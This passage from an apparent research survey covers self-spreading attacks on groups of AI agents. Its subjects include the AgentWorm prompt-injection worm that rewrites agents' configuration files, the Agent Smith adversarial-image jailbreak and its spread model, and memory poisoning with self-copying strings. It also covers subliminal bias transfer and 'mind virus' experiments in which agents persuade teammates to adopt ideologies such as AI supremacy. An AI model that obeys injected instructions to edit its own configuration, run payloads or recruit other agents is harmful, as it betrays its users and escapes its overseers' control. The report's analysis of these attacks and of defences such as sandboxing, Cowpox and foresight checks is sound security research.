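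The March version of the paper assumed that no agent ever recovers, so it projected that all 40,000 instances would end up infected, even with one contact per cycle. The current version allows for users cleaning up their agents. If half the infected agents recover each cycle, the worm dies out with one contact per cycle, but with five it persists in 37% to 58% of agents, depending on the model. The contact rates are assumptions, as the researchers didn't measure how often OpenClaw agents meet.

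### What has to arrive unchanged

A durable file keeps one host infectious, but infecting another host still requires a working copy of the payload. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed 30 chains per route for up to five hops.

| Route | Average hops completed (maximum 5) | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |
| Web link | 4.1 | 86% |
| Installed skill | 4.8 | 96% |

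If the rates per hop stayed constant, the worm would survive ten hops about 5% of the time on the direct route, 22% on the link route and 66% on the skill route.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the instructions are copied. On the direct route, a model rewrites them at every hop, which weakens them. A coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion, and the directions for editing the file grew vaguer. On the other two routes, the infected agent only has to pass on an address or the name of a skill, and the next agent gets the same full text from the attacker's page or package.

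This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The hop experiment appears to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model. On the direct route, that model's success rate fell from 96% in the main trials to 74% per hop, as one would expect if the copies got worse. But on the link route it rose from 66% to 86%, which worsening copies can't explain.

The worm's parts also differ in how exact they must be. A computer takes a command or a web address literally, so one wrong character can make it useless. The stolen records in Prompt Infection's note must also be exact, since a phone number with a wrong digit is useless to the thief. The persuasive text around these parts can vary. When a target hesitated, AgentWorm's infected agents wrote their own follow-up messages, and the attack often succeeded after several tries.

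The decay that Zhang and colleagues describe was a loss of persuasiveness. A reworded request can still work, but each rewording may make it less convincing, until an agent declines to edit its file. On the direct route, the infected agent checks for bad copies by asking the new host to paste back its updated file and comparing it with the original word by word. The researchers didn't test the worm without this check, so how much it helps is unknown.

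The researchers counted the worm as present if AGENTS.md contained certain keywords, a test that a garbled copy could pass. Their test for execution was stricter, because they checked for files that the payload would leave on the computer. On average, 71% of trials passed this second test, so the command usually survived at least the first hop.

The exact copies on the link route all depend on one page, and those on the skill route depend on one package. Taking down the page or package would stop new infections by that route, but direct messages have no such central point.

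### Warnings, command limits and sandboxes

Zhang and colleagues first took warnings from templates and guides that OpenClaw users share and added them to the agents' configuration files. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agents to treat outside content as data brought it to 53%. An explicit rule against changing their own configuration at the request of messages, web pages or skills brought it to 37%. When this rule failed, it was usually because the warning and the worm ended up in the same file. The model gave them equal authority and followed the worm, whose steps were more concrete.

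OpenClaw's settings offer stronger controls. Limiting the shell commands an agent may run stopped all three payloads, but the worm still got into the file in 75% of trials and into the agent's replies in 70%. Editing a file doesn't require the shell, so every infected agent still carried the worm and could pass it on, even though the payload didn't run.

Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox covers writing and editing files as well as running commands. In the test, the agent changed only a temporary copy of AGENTS.md, which disappeared at the end of the session. OpenClaw also lets users give the sandbox write access to the real workspace, and then the worm could presumably reach the original file.

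Few people seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none of them enabled it. More than half required a password or similar check to connect to the agent, but that doesn't help when the worm arrives through a connection the user has already approved. But only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

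### How realistic the test was

Zhang and colleagues claim that AgentWorm is more realistic than Morris II, and call it the first self-replicating worm demonstrated against a "production-scale" agent framework. The claim holds for the software, because they ran an unmodified release of OpenClaw with its default configuration, and the agents edited real files and ran real commands.

The test environment was much less realistic. All the agents ran on one computer and communicated through a relay that stood in for Telegram and the other apps. No other conversations distracted them, and no person was there to notice a strange request. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

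The test of the skill route, which had the highest success rate (81%), also skipped a step because the researchers had installed the malicious skills in advance. The 81% therefore measures how often agents obeyed a skill they already had. It doesn't show whether an agent would install an unknown skill on another agent's recommendation, or whether ClawHub's scanner would let the skill through.

The paper also says that a single message starts the infection, but in the trials the infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. The first attempt, which could itself include several messages, succeeded 46.5% of the time on average across the four models. The researchers left Claude out of the trials because of regional access restrictions and usage policies.

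Whether AgentWorm exposes a flaw in OpenClaw is disputed. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to its maintainers before publication and argue that the design is at fault. According to its documentation, OpenClaw normally takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox, and it isn't designed to protect an agent shared by people who don't trust each other. A group chat open to strangers falls outside what OpenClaw is designed to protect, but a user who lets in only friends could still receive the worm from a friend's infected agent.

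## Agent Smith: a jailbreak carried by an image

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, February 2024) describes a picture that spreads through a group of AI agents and makes nearly all of them produce a harmful sentence. It appeared a month before the first Morris II paper. The researchers called the jailbreak infectious because an attacker has to plant it in only one agent. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 version of the model that the Morris II image worm targeted. LLaVA-1.5 is now long outdated, but later work on defences starts from the paper's equation for the spread.

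### Ten pictures and a random partner

Each agent played a character whose hobby, catchphrase and other traits came from a dataset of villagers in the video game *Animal Crossing*. The agent remembered its last three exchanges and had an album of ten pictures.

In every round, the software split the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them off. Each pair then had a short chat:

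1. The questioner wrote a plan naming a picture it would like to talk about.
2. A search program picked the picture in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. It used CLIP, an embedding model that handles both texts and pictures.
3. The questioner looked at the picture and asked a question about it.
4. The answerer received the picture and the question, and replied.

The software then added the exchange to both agents' text histories, but added the picture only to the answerer's album. If the album was full, the software removed the oldest picture.

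An album like this is a very small retrieval store, in which each picture has only nine competitors.

### Three conditions for the picture

The attacker places one altered picture in one album and then does nothing more. Gu and colleagues set out three conditions that an ideal picture would meet:

- Whatever plan the questioner writes, the search picks this picture from the album.
- Whatever the questioner has talked about before, the picture makes it ask a harmful question.
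- Whatever the answerer has talked about before, the picture makes it give a harmful answer.

In the experiments, the harmful question and the harmful answer were the same fixed sentence, chosen from a list of sentences that LLaVA normally handled safely. An agent counted as infected only if it produced that sentence exactly. The attack also worked in one test where the target output was a command in a format that other software could execute.

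To make the picture, the researchers recorded harmless chats between agents and used 512 of them to adjust an ordinary image step by step. Each adjustment raised CLIP's score for how well the image matched the recorded plans, or made LLaVA more likely to produce the harmful sentence. This requires access to the internals of both models. The researchers either changed only a narrow border or altered the whole picture very slightly, by at most 8 or 16 levels per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

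Simpler attacks infected no agents, whether they used a picture with readable instructions written on it or a text prompt planted in an agent's chat history.

### The model never draws the picture

LLaVA can take in images but produces only text. In each chat it writes the plan, the question and the answer, while ordinary software finds the image file, sends it to the answerer and saves it in the answerer's album. The software therefore does the copying, as with the Morris II image worm. The model contributes to the spread only by writing the plan, and the attacker tunes the image so that almost any plan will retrieve it.

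This separates the picture's spread from its effect. A picture that meets only the first condition still moves from album to album but doesn't jailbreak any agents. Something similar happened when the researchers narrowed the altered border to four pixels. In three cases they examined, the picture kept spreading quickly, but fewer of the agents carrying it produced the exact sentence. Many of them wrote something similar or added irrelevant text, so the exact-match test made the attack look weaker than it was. On the project's website, Gu and colleagues attribute most failures to this loss of effect.

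Training the model to refuse more reliably would therefore only reduce the harmful outputs. Agents that behave normally could still pass the picture on, and it might take effect later if it reached an agent with a weaker model.

### The spread equation

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with three probabilities. Call an agent a carrier if the picture is in its album.

- *β*, the infection probability, is the chance that a carrier passes the picture on when it questions an agent that doesn't have it.
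- *α*, the symptom probability, is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful sentence in a given round.
- *γ*, the recovery probability, is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round.

Let *c* be the share of agents that are carriers. *N* agents have *N*/2 chats per round. A chat can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the picture and the answerer doesn't, which has probability *c*(1 − *c*) when pairs are random. The answerer never sends a picture from its own album, so a carrier can infect another agent only when it is the questioner, in about half the rounds.

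The expected number of new carriers is (*N*/2) × *βc*(1 − *c*), and dividing by *N* turns this into a share of all agents. Over the same round, a share *γc* recovers. The share of carriers in the next round is therefore

*c*′ = *c* + *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

At the start almost nobody has the picture, so 1 − *c* is close to 1 and the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *β*/2 − *γ* per round. It grows only if *β* > 2*γ*. (The reproduction number *R* is *β*/2*γ* here, since a carrier infects *β*/2 others per round and stays infectious for 1/*γ* rounds on average.) Growth stops when gains equal losses, that is, when *β*(1 − *c*)/2 = *γ*. Solving for *c* gives the long-run share of carriers:

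*c* = 1 − 2*γ*/*β*

The share of agents that show symptoms is *α* times this. If *β* is at most 2*γ*, the picture dies out no matter how many agents had it at first.

The paper's default values are *α* = 0.95, *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are carriers. Of the 500 chats, 500 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 45 pair a questioner that has the picture with an answerer that doesn't, and 80% of these, or 36, produce a new carrier. Ten carriers recover, so the next round begins with 126. At 750 carriers, about 94 such chats produce 75 new carriers while 75 recover, so the number stays level. About 713 of the 750, or 71.25% of all agents, show symptoms in any one round.

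In this example, the number of carriers initially grows by a factor of 1.3 each round. At that rate, it takes about 26 rounds to go from one carrier to a thousand, and about 26 more to reach a million. The time needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, which is why the paper's title describes jailbreaking a million agents "exponentially fast".

A constant *γ* is a rough approximation. Carriers recover only when newer pictures push the altered one out of the album. In an album of two, this takes two turns as answerer, or about four rounds, so *γ* should be about 0.25. With that value, the formula predicts that only half the agents will be carriers in the long run, even if *β* = 1. But in the experiments with albums of two, more than 90% of agents were infected at the same time after 23 or 24 rounds. This is probably because once most agents have the picture, most of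 the pictures arriving in an album are new copies of it. Recovery becomes rarer as the infection spreads, which the equation leaves out.

### What ran on real models

The main experiments used 256 agents, all running real models, and began with one altered picture in one album. In the harder version, in which agents wrote longer and more varied messages, a picture with a six-pixel border infected 10% of the agents by round 8, 81% by round 16 and 98% by round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached 32 agents after 32 rounds.

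The attack also worked on a larger version of LLaVA and on InstructBLIP, another openly available model. In a group split evenly between LLaVA and InstructBLIP agents, it infected almost all of them, but the researchers had tuned the image used in that test on both models.

The run with a million agents also used real models, and 32 rounds took nearly a month on eight high-end graphics processors. To save computing time, the researchers started with the picture in 1,024 agents' albums, about one in a thousand, instead of just one. By round 22, 96% of the agents were infected.

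A caption on the paper's first page, however, says that the picture went into one randomly chosen agent's memory and infected about 100% of a million agents after 27 to 31 rounds. The equation rules out that speed as a typical result. Even with *β* = 1 and no recovery, the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average, so starting from one carrier instead of the 1,024 used in the actual run would add about 17 rounds. The claim that one picture can infect a million agents is a reasonable extrapolation from the smaller experiments, but nobody has tested it at that size.

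From the equation alone, Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, again with *β* = 1 and no recovery. They treat time as continuous, which slightly overstates the speed. Calculating round by round gives a difference of about 17 rounds.

### How exact the pixels must be

In the basic set-up, the software passes on the image file unchanged, so every copy is exact. Real applications often shrink or compress images, so another experiment altered them in transit. It resized images at random to between 224 and 448 pixels, mirrored half, and applied JPEG compression to half. The infection still reached about 90% of agents, though that share then fluctuated from round to round.

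The attackers prepared for this by applying the same three kinds of damage while tuning the picture. They also allowed larger changes to it, either a 16-pixel border or up to 32 steps per pixel. On a picture 336 pixels wide, a 16-pixel border covers about 18% of the area, compared with 9% for the eight-pixel border in the main experiments.

So the pixels can change as long as the pattern they form survives. An attacker who knows what an application does to images can make a pattern that tolerates it, but the picture will be more conspicuous. The test doesn't show how well a picture tuned without such preparation would work, or what would happen after damage the attacker hadn't expected, such as heavy cropping. Gu and colleagues mention a possible defence called purification, in which another model cleans an image of hidden patterns, but they didn't try it.

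### Cowpox: a cure that spreads like the disease

The equation gives defenders the target of getting *β* down to 2*γ* or below. Gu and colleagues left open how to do this in practice. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes countering the jailbreak image with another image, assuming that a defender controls only a few agents in a large system and can't change the rest.

A language model checks each guarded agent's chats for harmful content. If it finds any, the agent replaces the picture used in that chat with a cure. One way to make the cure is to alter the malicious picture further until the search ranks it above the original. In most cases this also removes the harmful effect, probably because the new changes overwrite the old ones. The other way is to start from a harmless picture and raise its ranking by the same method.

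The cure then spreads the same way as the attack. An infected agent that receives it has both images in its album, but the search now retrieves the cure, so the agent talks about that harmless image and sends it on instead. By this report's definition, the cure is also an input-borne replicator, but with harmless content.

Wu and colleagues also work out when the cure displaces the malicious picture. In the long run, nearly every agent will have received one picture or the other, so the outcome depends on what happens when a cured agent meets an infected one. Each is equally likely to be the questioner, so the cure takes over if it converts infected agents more often than the malicious picture converts cured ones. Ranking higher than the malicious picture in the search is enough to ensure this. The proof assumes that agents never forget anything, but agents with ten-picture albums do.

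In the main test, the researchers guarded 4 of 128 agents. At round 50, between 0% and 3% of agents were infected, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. But a guarded agent can't make a cure until the malicious picture reaches it, so the infection spread widely first. At the peak, 55% to 78% of agents were infected at once, and by round 32, between 84% and 92% had been infected at least once. With 16 guarded agents, the peak fell to about 40%.

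The system therefore recovers, but most agents will already have produced the harmful output. That may be tolerable if the output is an offensive sentence, but recovering 20 rounds later doesn't help if it is a command that deletes files.

The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. It was wrong about 15% of the time when given a single exchange, but a picture that spreads widely will pass the guarded agents many times, and one detection is enough to start the cure.

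An attacker who obtains the cure can turn it back into a jailbreak. Wu and colleagues tested this by tuning the cure to rank even higher while restoring the harmful effect, then releasing the new picture at round 65. It caused a second outbreak, with a lower peak than the first. They argue that the defender has the easier task, because the cure only has to rank highly, while the attacker's picture must also jailbreak the model. That seems right for any single exchange, but the attacker always moves first, and each attack can do damage before a new cure arrives.

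### Checking for infection before each chat

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that Cowpox replaces one dominant picture with another. Cured agents keep retrieving the cure, so their conversations become monotonous, a limitation Wu and colleagues had themselves acknowledged. The newer defence, published in May 2026, removes the malicious picture without adding another.

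Before talking to anyone, each agent privately simulates its next conversations, playing several different characters. These characters normally choose different pictures and talk about different things, but if the agent is infected, they all choose the same picture and say much the same thing. The defence measures how varied the pictures and text are, and treats the agent as infected if both measures fall below thresholds taken from uninfected agents.

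The defence then looks for the picture. If the agent's rehearsed conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the picture has probably just arrived, so the defence deletes the newest picture and the newest exchange. Otherwise it splits the album in half, repeats the rehearsal with each half, and keeps splitting any half that still seems infected. Once a suspicious group contains three pictures or fewer, the defence deletes the whole group.

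In tests with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, at most 5.47% (seven agents) produced the harmful output within 64 rounds. In most settings none did, because the defence removed the picture before the first chat. Ma and colleagues also ran one version of the attack against four models and compared the two defences. In the table, "ever" is the share of agents infected at least once, and "peak" is the largest share infected in any one round.

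| Model | No defence (ever / peak) | Cowpox (ever / peak) | Foresight defence (ever / peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% / 100% | 95% / 41% | 0% / 0% |
| InternVL2 | 100% / 92% | 100% / 74% | 0% / 0% |
| InstructBLIP | 100% / 92% | 100% / 74% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% / 91% | 100% / 83% | 0% / 0% |

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks because the foresight defence runs on every agent, whereas Cowpox was designed for a defender who can change only a few. The paper's data also seem to contain a mistake, since the infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to the last digit in all three conditions, which is very unlikely for two different models.

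The defence's rehearsal takes twice as long with four characters as with one, but detection is poor with fewer than four. In separate tests on 800 agents, the defence detected between 88% and 100% of infected agents but also flagged 6% to 7% of healthy ones. If every agent checks itself before every chat, a healthy agent would have about four false alarms in 64 rounds. In a test on 1,000 agents, the deletion step removed 97.7% of the malicious pictures but also about a fifth of the harmless ones.

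The foresight defence preserved the variety of retrieved pictures better than Cowpox. On LLaVA, variety stayed at the level of an uninfected system, while under Cowpox it averaged 69% to 78% of that level. The foresight defence did less well on InternVL2, where variety had dropped to 54% by the last round.

Ma and colleagues argue that their method is hard to evade, because a picture that spreads well has to dominate retrieval, which makes it detectable. They didn't test the method against an attacker trying to evade it, and the spread equation suggests that one might succeed with a picture that spreads without dominating retrieval. If the search retrieved the picture in only 30% of chats and carriers lost it with a probability of 0.1 per round, *β* would still be above 2*γ*, and in the long run a third of the agents would carry it. A carrier's rehearsals might well look varied enough to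 escape detection.

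## Jailbreaks and biases that spread through text

In Agent Smith, ordinary software copied the image file, so the model could not damage it. Text passing between agents usually has no such protection, because each agent writes its own message and may reword, shorten or leave out what it has read. How much of the text has to survive this rewriting varies between experiments, from a whole string of characters in one to little more than a three-digit number in another.

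### Strings that make a model repeat them

In *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied groups of agents that exchange messages over many rounds to complete a task. An attacker gives one agent a string and hopes it will spread through the agents' messages until it has compromised them all. For this to work, an agent that reads the string must be very likely to repeat it, whatever else is in the agent's memory. GIGA, the researchers' method for finding such strings, succeeded in finding them in settings where earlier attacks often failed.

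Software writes strings like these by estimating how each token affects the probability of the desired output, trying replacements and keeping the ones that help. The result is often gibberish. Self-copying makes the search harder because the desired output includes the string itself, so every replacement also changes the target.

The search keeps a token only because it works in combination with the tokens around it. Since the string has no meaning that could preserve its effect, changing a single token may make it fail, and even a low rate of copying errors compounds quickly. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99% of the time. It would reproduce a 40-token string without error about 67% of the time, and the string would get through five hops intact only about 13% of the time.

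Yu and colleagues report that GIGA can get past a defence that rewrites prompts. If the rewriter is itself a language model, the string may make it repeat the string too, so the result doesn't show that a reworded string still works.

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the property that makes such strings spread also incapacitates the agent. A model's output normally depends on everything in its context, so a string that the model repeats whatever the context contains must outweigh the rest, including the agent's task. If an agent responds to a request for code by printing the string, it writes no code and uses no tools. It can't carry out a complicated payload, and its user will probably notice that something is wrong.

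### False claims in text memories

A malicious entry in an agent's memory can do harm without spreading. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) manipulated three kinds of agent by planting entries in their long-term memories or retrieval stores. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than 0.1% of the entries were malicious. If several agents share one memory, a single malicious entry can reach all of them.

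*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, in which each agent has its own memory. In a simulated town, agents talk in pairs about questions such as which food truck is famous for its tacos. One agent asks a question, the other answers using the closest match in its memory, and the first saves the answer. Then they swap roles. One attacker starts with false answers in its memory and tries to get the rest of the town to believe them.

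Men and colleagues first added a string to each false claim to make searches more likely to find the claim. This worked once, but the agent that found the claim then answered in its own words and left out the string. The claim's retrieval score fell from 0.87 to 0.67 at the next step and 0.59 at the one after, too low for it to be retrieved ahead of even irrelevant memories. They call this loss "toxicity disappearing".

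Their own method adds a plain-English order to copy everything, modelled on the Morris II prompt, and a second tuned string that makes the model follow that order. With these additions, the retrieval score started at 0.80 and was still 0.72 at the sixth step. The second string made most of the difference. Copies were scored on how closely they matched the original, averaged over five agent personalities. The full method scored 0.74, the plain-English order alone 0.27, and a claim with no copying instructions 0.20. All the agents ran Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, whereas the commercial models in the Morris II tests had copied well from plain English alone.

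The researchers also describe a failed chain that began with a false claim about who was hosting a charity run. The first copy kept the false host's name and the tuned text but lost the instruction to copy. The next agent mistook the random words in the tuned text for clues and guessed, in fluent prose, that the named organisation was the host. The false claim survived, but without the tuned text, later searches would be less likely to find it.

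### How the shape of the network matters

Men and colleagues tested towns where all the agents could talk to each other, towns where the agents formed a line and spoke only to their neighbours, and star-shaped towns where several lines met at a central agent. The table gives the highest share of false answers in a multiple-choice test over 150 rounds. Each figure is an average over towns where 1%, 50% or 99% of the agents knew the right answers at the start.

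| Network | No attacker | Retrieval string only | Retrieval and copying strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected, 6 agents | 15% | 97% | 100% |
| Everyone connected, 20 agents | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| Everyone connected, 100 agents | 13% | 32% | 85% |
| Line, 20 agents | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| Star, 20 agents | 14% | 20% | 39% |

In a town of six, the attacker can mislead everyone directly, so copying adds little. Copying matters much more in a town of 100, where the attacker seldom meets any given agent. In line and star networks, most agents never meet the attacker, and without the copying string the share of false answers stopped rising after about 40 rounds.

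The 44% in the line may understate how far the full method would spread with more time. An agent can receive an answer from a given neighbour only once every four rounds. If it picks one of the five test questions at random, a particular false answer takes about 20 rounds to cross each link, even with perfect copying. At that rate, the answer travels seven or eight agents from the attacker in 150 rounds. When nearly every agent in the line knew the truth at the start, the share of false answers took 130 rounds to reach 30%, so it was probably still rising when the test ended.

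The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The paper's individual results for 20 agents are all multiples of 1/95, as they would be if each came from one run with 19 targets and five questions. Small differences between them therefore mean little, though the large gap in the 100-agent town appeared at all three starting mixes. The figures are also not infection rates, because the test counted false answers rather than working copies, and an agent can believe something false about tacos without being able to infect others.

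The method needs access to the internals of both the language model and the search model, and a separate retrieval string for each question. Men and colleagues acknowledge that it works only on agents with an explicit search step, not on agents that reflect on their memories or screen them for harmful text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, similarly criticizes multi-agent attacks for often assuming explicit retrieval or random pairing. Text memory remains a concern because, as *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes, an agent can save outside text during a harmless session and later treat it as an instruction.

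Despite the paper's title, the experiment spread an idea rather than a jailbreak. A request to name a food truck gives no grounds for refusal, and Llama answered it from its memory, as the software instructed. The idea was not quite a meme, since the agents passed it on only when asked. The same strings could presumably carry a real jailbreak, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Subliminal prompting

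Rewording can break a string that must be copied exactly, and a filter on the agents' messages can catch an openly malicious instruction. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) claims that an attack can avoid both problems by spreading a bias that no message mentions.

In subliminal learning, a model trained on meaningless data from a biased model picks up the bias. Subliminal prompting has a similar effect without any training. For example, if a prompt tells a model to love the number 613, the model may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. One proposed explanation is that some tokens are entangled inside the model, so that making one more likely also makes another more likely. Later research suggests that this explains only part of the effect. The entangled tokens also differ between models, so a number that makes one model more likely to name the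 lion may have no effect on another.

For each animal, the researchers tried all thousand three-digit numbers and picked the ten that most increased the model's preference for it. They arranged six agents in a chain, all running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The first, Agent 0, had a system prompt to love the chosen number, while the others had a neutral prompt. Each agent wrote an answer and an order for the next agent. In a second arrangement, replies also travelled back up the chain, but this made no significant difference.

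After each conversation, the researchers gave every agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it to name its favourite animal, collecting 200 short replies. They did this for 20 conversations per number and discarded those in which an agent had named the target animal (fewer than 1%).

They also ran the experiment with ten randomly chosen numbers. This control mattered because talking enthusiastically about any number could make an animal more popular. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after talking about the selected numbers than after random ones. The last row is the median across all ten animals in the paper.

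| Target animal | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Median of ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

By Agent 5, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. The paper also reports increases of up to 7.2 times at Agent 5, but that figure compares the best of ten selected numbers with the average random number. The ten selected numbers for that animal, the kangaroo, averaged an increase of 1.8 times.

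An agent can name the lion many times as often as the baseline model and still name it rarely. With the strongest number, Agent 0 named the lion 1,386 times as often as the baseline, a model that had not taken part in any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the baseline model must have named it in less than 0.08% of replies. Agent 5's rate was 9.4 times the baseline, so it named the lion in fewer than one reply in 140.

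Agents 1 to 5 ran the same model with the same system prompt, so the decline in bias from one agent to the next probably comes from changes that made the messages less effective. Weckbecker and colleagues report that agents occasionally failed to mention the number.

### Whether the bias replicates

No message mentions the lion, but the messages do carry a recognisable three-digit number from agent to agent. In the opening request, the user asks Agent 0 to ensure that everyone mentions the number often and with enthusiasm. The instruction to pass it on is therefore explicit, and the digits have to arrive unchanged even if the words around them change.

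The number can be called a replicator because an agent that reads about it tends to pass it on, and the next agent shows the same bias. Papadopoulos and colleagues' definition of a mind virus includes this kind of transfer, since it covers agents that infect others unintentionally.

However, the copies had less effect at each hop. More contacts can make up for copies that fail outright, but if each copy is weaker than the last, more contacts only spread a fainter bias to more agents. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest having Agent 0 repeat its message, and they expect networks built around a central hub to be especially vulnerable. But a hub that influences every agent directly is broadcasting, so the other agents don't need to pass anything on.

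The number therefore seems to be a poor replicator that lasts a few hops. It carries the preference for lions with it. The experiment doesn't show that the preference could spread by itself, because every conversation was about a number.

This also weakens the claim that the attack escapes both kinds of defence, neither of which the researchers tested. A filter for mentions of lions would find nothing, but a filter for irrelevant material might well flag office agents praising the number 613 to each other.

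### Jailbreak, persona or neither

The best evidence for calling the bias a jailbreak is a test of truthfulness. Weckbecker and colleagues selected numbers that made Qwen more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and passed them along a chain of three agents. After the conversations, Agent 0 was on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate with the "deceitful" numbers than with the "truthful" ones. The gap was 0.6 points for Agent 1 and 0.4 for Agent 2.

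These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Talking about a number at all lowered the score more. Agent 2 scored about 74% with either kind of number, while the model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation. The model also had nothing to refuse, and getting a few more questions wrong is not a jailbreak. *Thought Virus* first had "Viral Misalignment" in its title, but the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML uses the weaker phrase "Spreading Subliminal Biases".

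The carried content here is a bias rather than a jailbreak or a persona, and the four kinds of carried content don't include biases. The later agents become slightly more likely to give one answer to one question, but they don't take on a name, a manner of speaking or a loyalty. The case for calling it a persona trait is somewhat better than the case for calling it a jailbreak, because having a favourite animal is part of being a character, and Agent 0's prompt tells it to express its love of a number in everything it writes.

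Subliminal effects can be much stronger than this in a single model. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) combined many weak cues, such as typos or the choice between two phrasings of a sentence. Qwen3-8B answered no to a moral question with 94% probability after one version of an irrelevant story, and yes with 99.93% probability after another version with the same meaning. Prompts built this way often worked on other models too, and frontier reasoning models were also susceptible.

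Boix-Adsera and Tessler studied how such prompts steer a model but did not study whether they spread between agents. An agent that retold the story in its own words would probably lose most of the cues, because they are in the wording. In that case, this stronger kind of control would spread only if agents copied the text almost exactly, a requirement Thought Virus was meant to avoid.

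## Mind viruses: ideas and actions that agents persuade each other to adopt

Weckbecker and colleagues tried to spread a fondness for lions through messages that never mentioned lions. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues instead studied agents that openly try to persuade other agents to adopt an idea or perform an action. The researchers call an idea or instruction that spreads this way a mind virus. It spreads only when an agent agrees to save it and pass it to the next agent.

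The starting texts came from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the texts that had spread best. The researchers tested them in two settings. The first was a team of coding agents that could all talk to each other throughout the session. The second was a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it and later raised it with an agent it hadn't met.

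### Six agents and a coding project

Six agents shared a computer and a queue of programming tasks. Five were ordinary coding agents that could edit files, run commands, message each other and keep notes in a MEMORY.md file. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it. Its only tool was messaging, so it had to persuade the others. Each agent had 30 turns.

In one arrangement, the sixth agent could message everyone. In the other, it could reach only one agent, which could reach the remaining four.

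At the end, the ordinary agents received a notice that their context was about to disappear and got one last turn to write down what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried scoring the whole session, but agents sometimes voiced an idea in their messages without adopting it. Questioning the agents afterwards didn't work either, because the unexpected questions confused some models.

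Two of the four ideologies were benign: the protection of whales and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration and rights. The two harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and the dominance of a single country (with separate versions for China, the United States and Germany).

The harmful ideologies generally spread less well. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted AI supremacy, while those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. AI welfare spread on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't write it to memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to a lack of ability, which is a little puzzling, since DeepSeek agents recorded AI supremacy in the same file.

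The criteria for counting an agent as infected also differed between ideas. A memory file about whales scored only 1 if the agent had retold a whale story and passed it along. To score 3, the agent had to add something, such as a new argument or a conservation tool. For AI supremacy, an agent could probably score 3 by repeating slogans. This makes the advantage of the benign ideas more convincing, at least for whales, because the whale idea spread better under a stricter test. But the whale test also excludes agents that relay the story to everybody without adding anything, even though they spread the idea too.

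These results have a larger problem as evidence of self-copying. When the sixth agent could message the whole team, it did much of the converting itself, which didn't require its converts to message anyone. The arrangement with a single contact is a better test, because the idea could reach the other four agents only if the contact passed it on. Adoption was low in that arrangement. The contact infected others in some trials, but usually the idea stopped with it. However, the search had developed the texts in the fully connected team, so texts developed for the single-contact arrangement might have done better.

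### Whales and machine sovereignty

In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the sixth agent asked its teammates what insight they had last brought up from the deep, and talked about whale culture. An agent that had been writing a simple cipher replied that it had learned from its tests that preservation matters. The sixth agent then proposed a project to map underwater microphones and separate whale calls from ship noise. The agent assigned this work sent other agents a specification for sperm whale clicks, so the idea was now spreading between agents that had all started the session uninfected.

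The team wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but it had no access to email. The memory files contained project plans and reflections about whales, but little of the opening message. The sixth agent had been prompted to have others retell the story in their own words, and the idea evidently persisted when they did.

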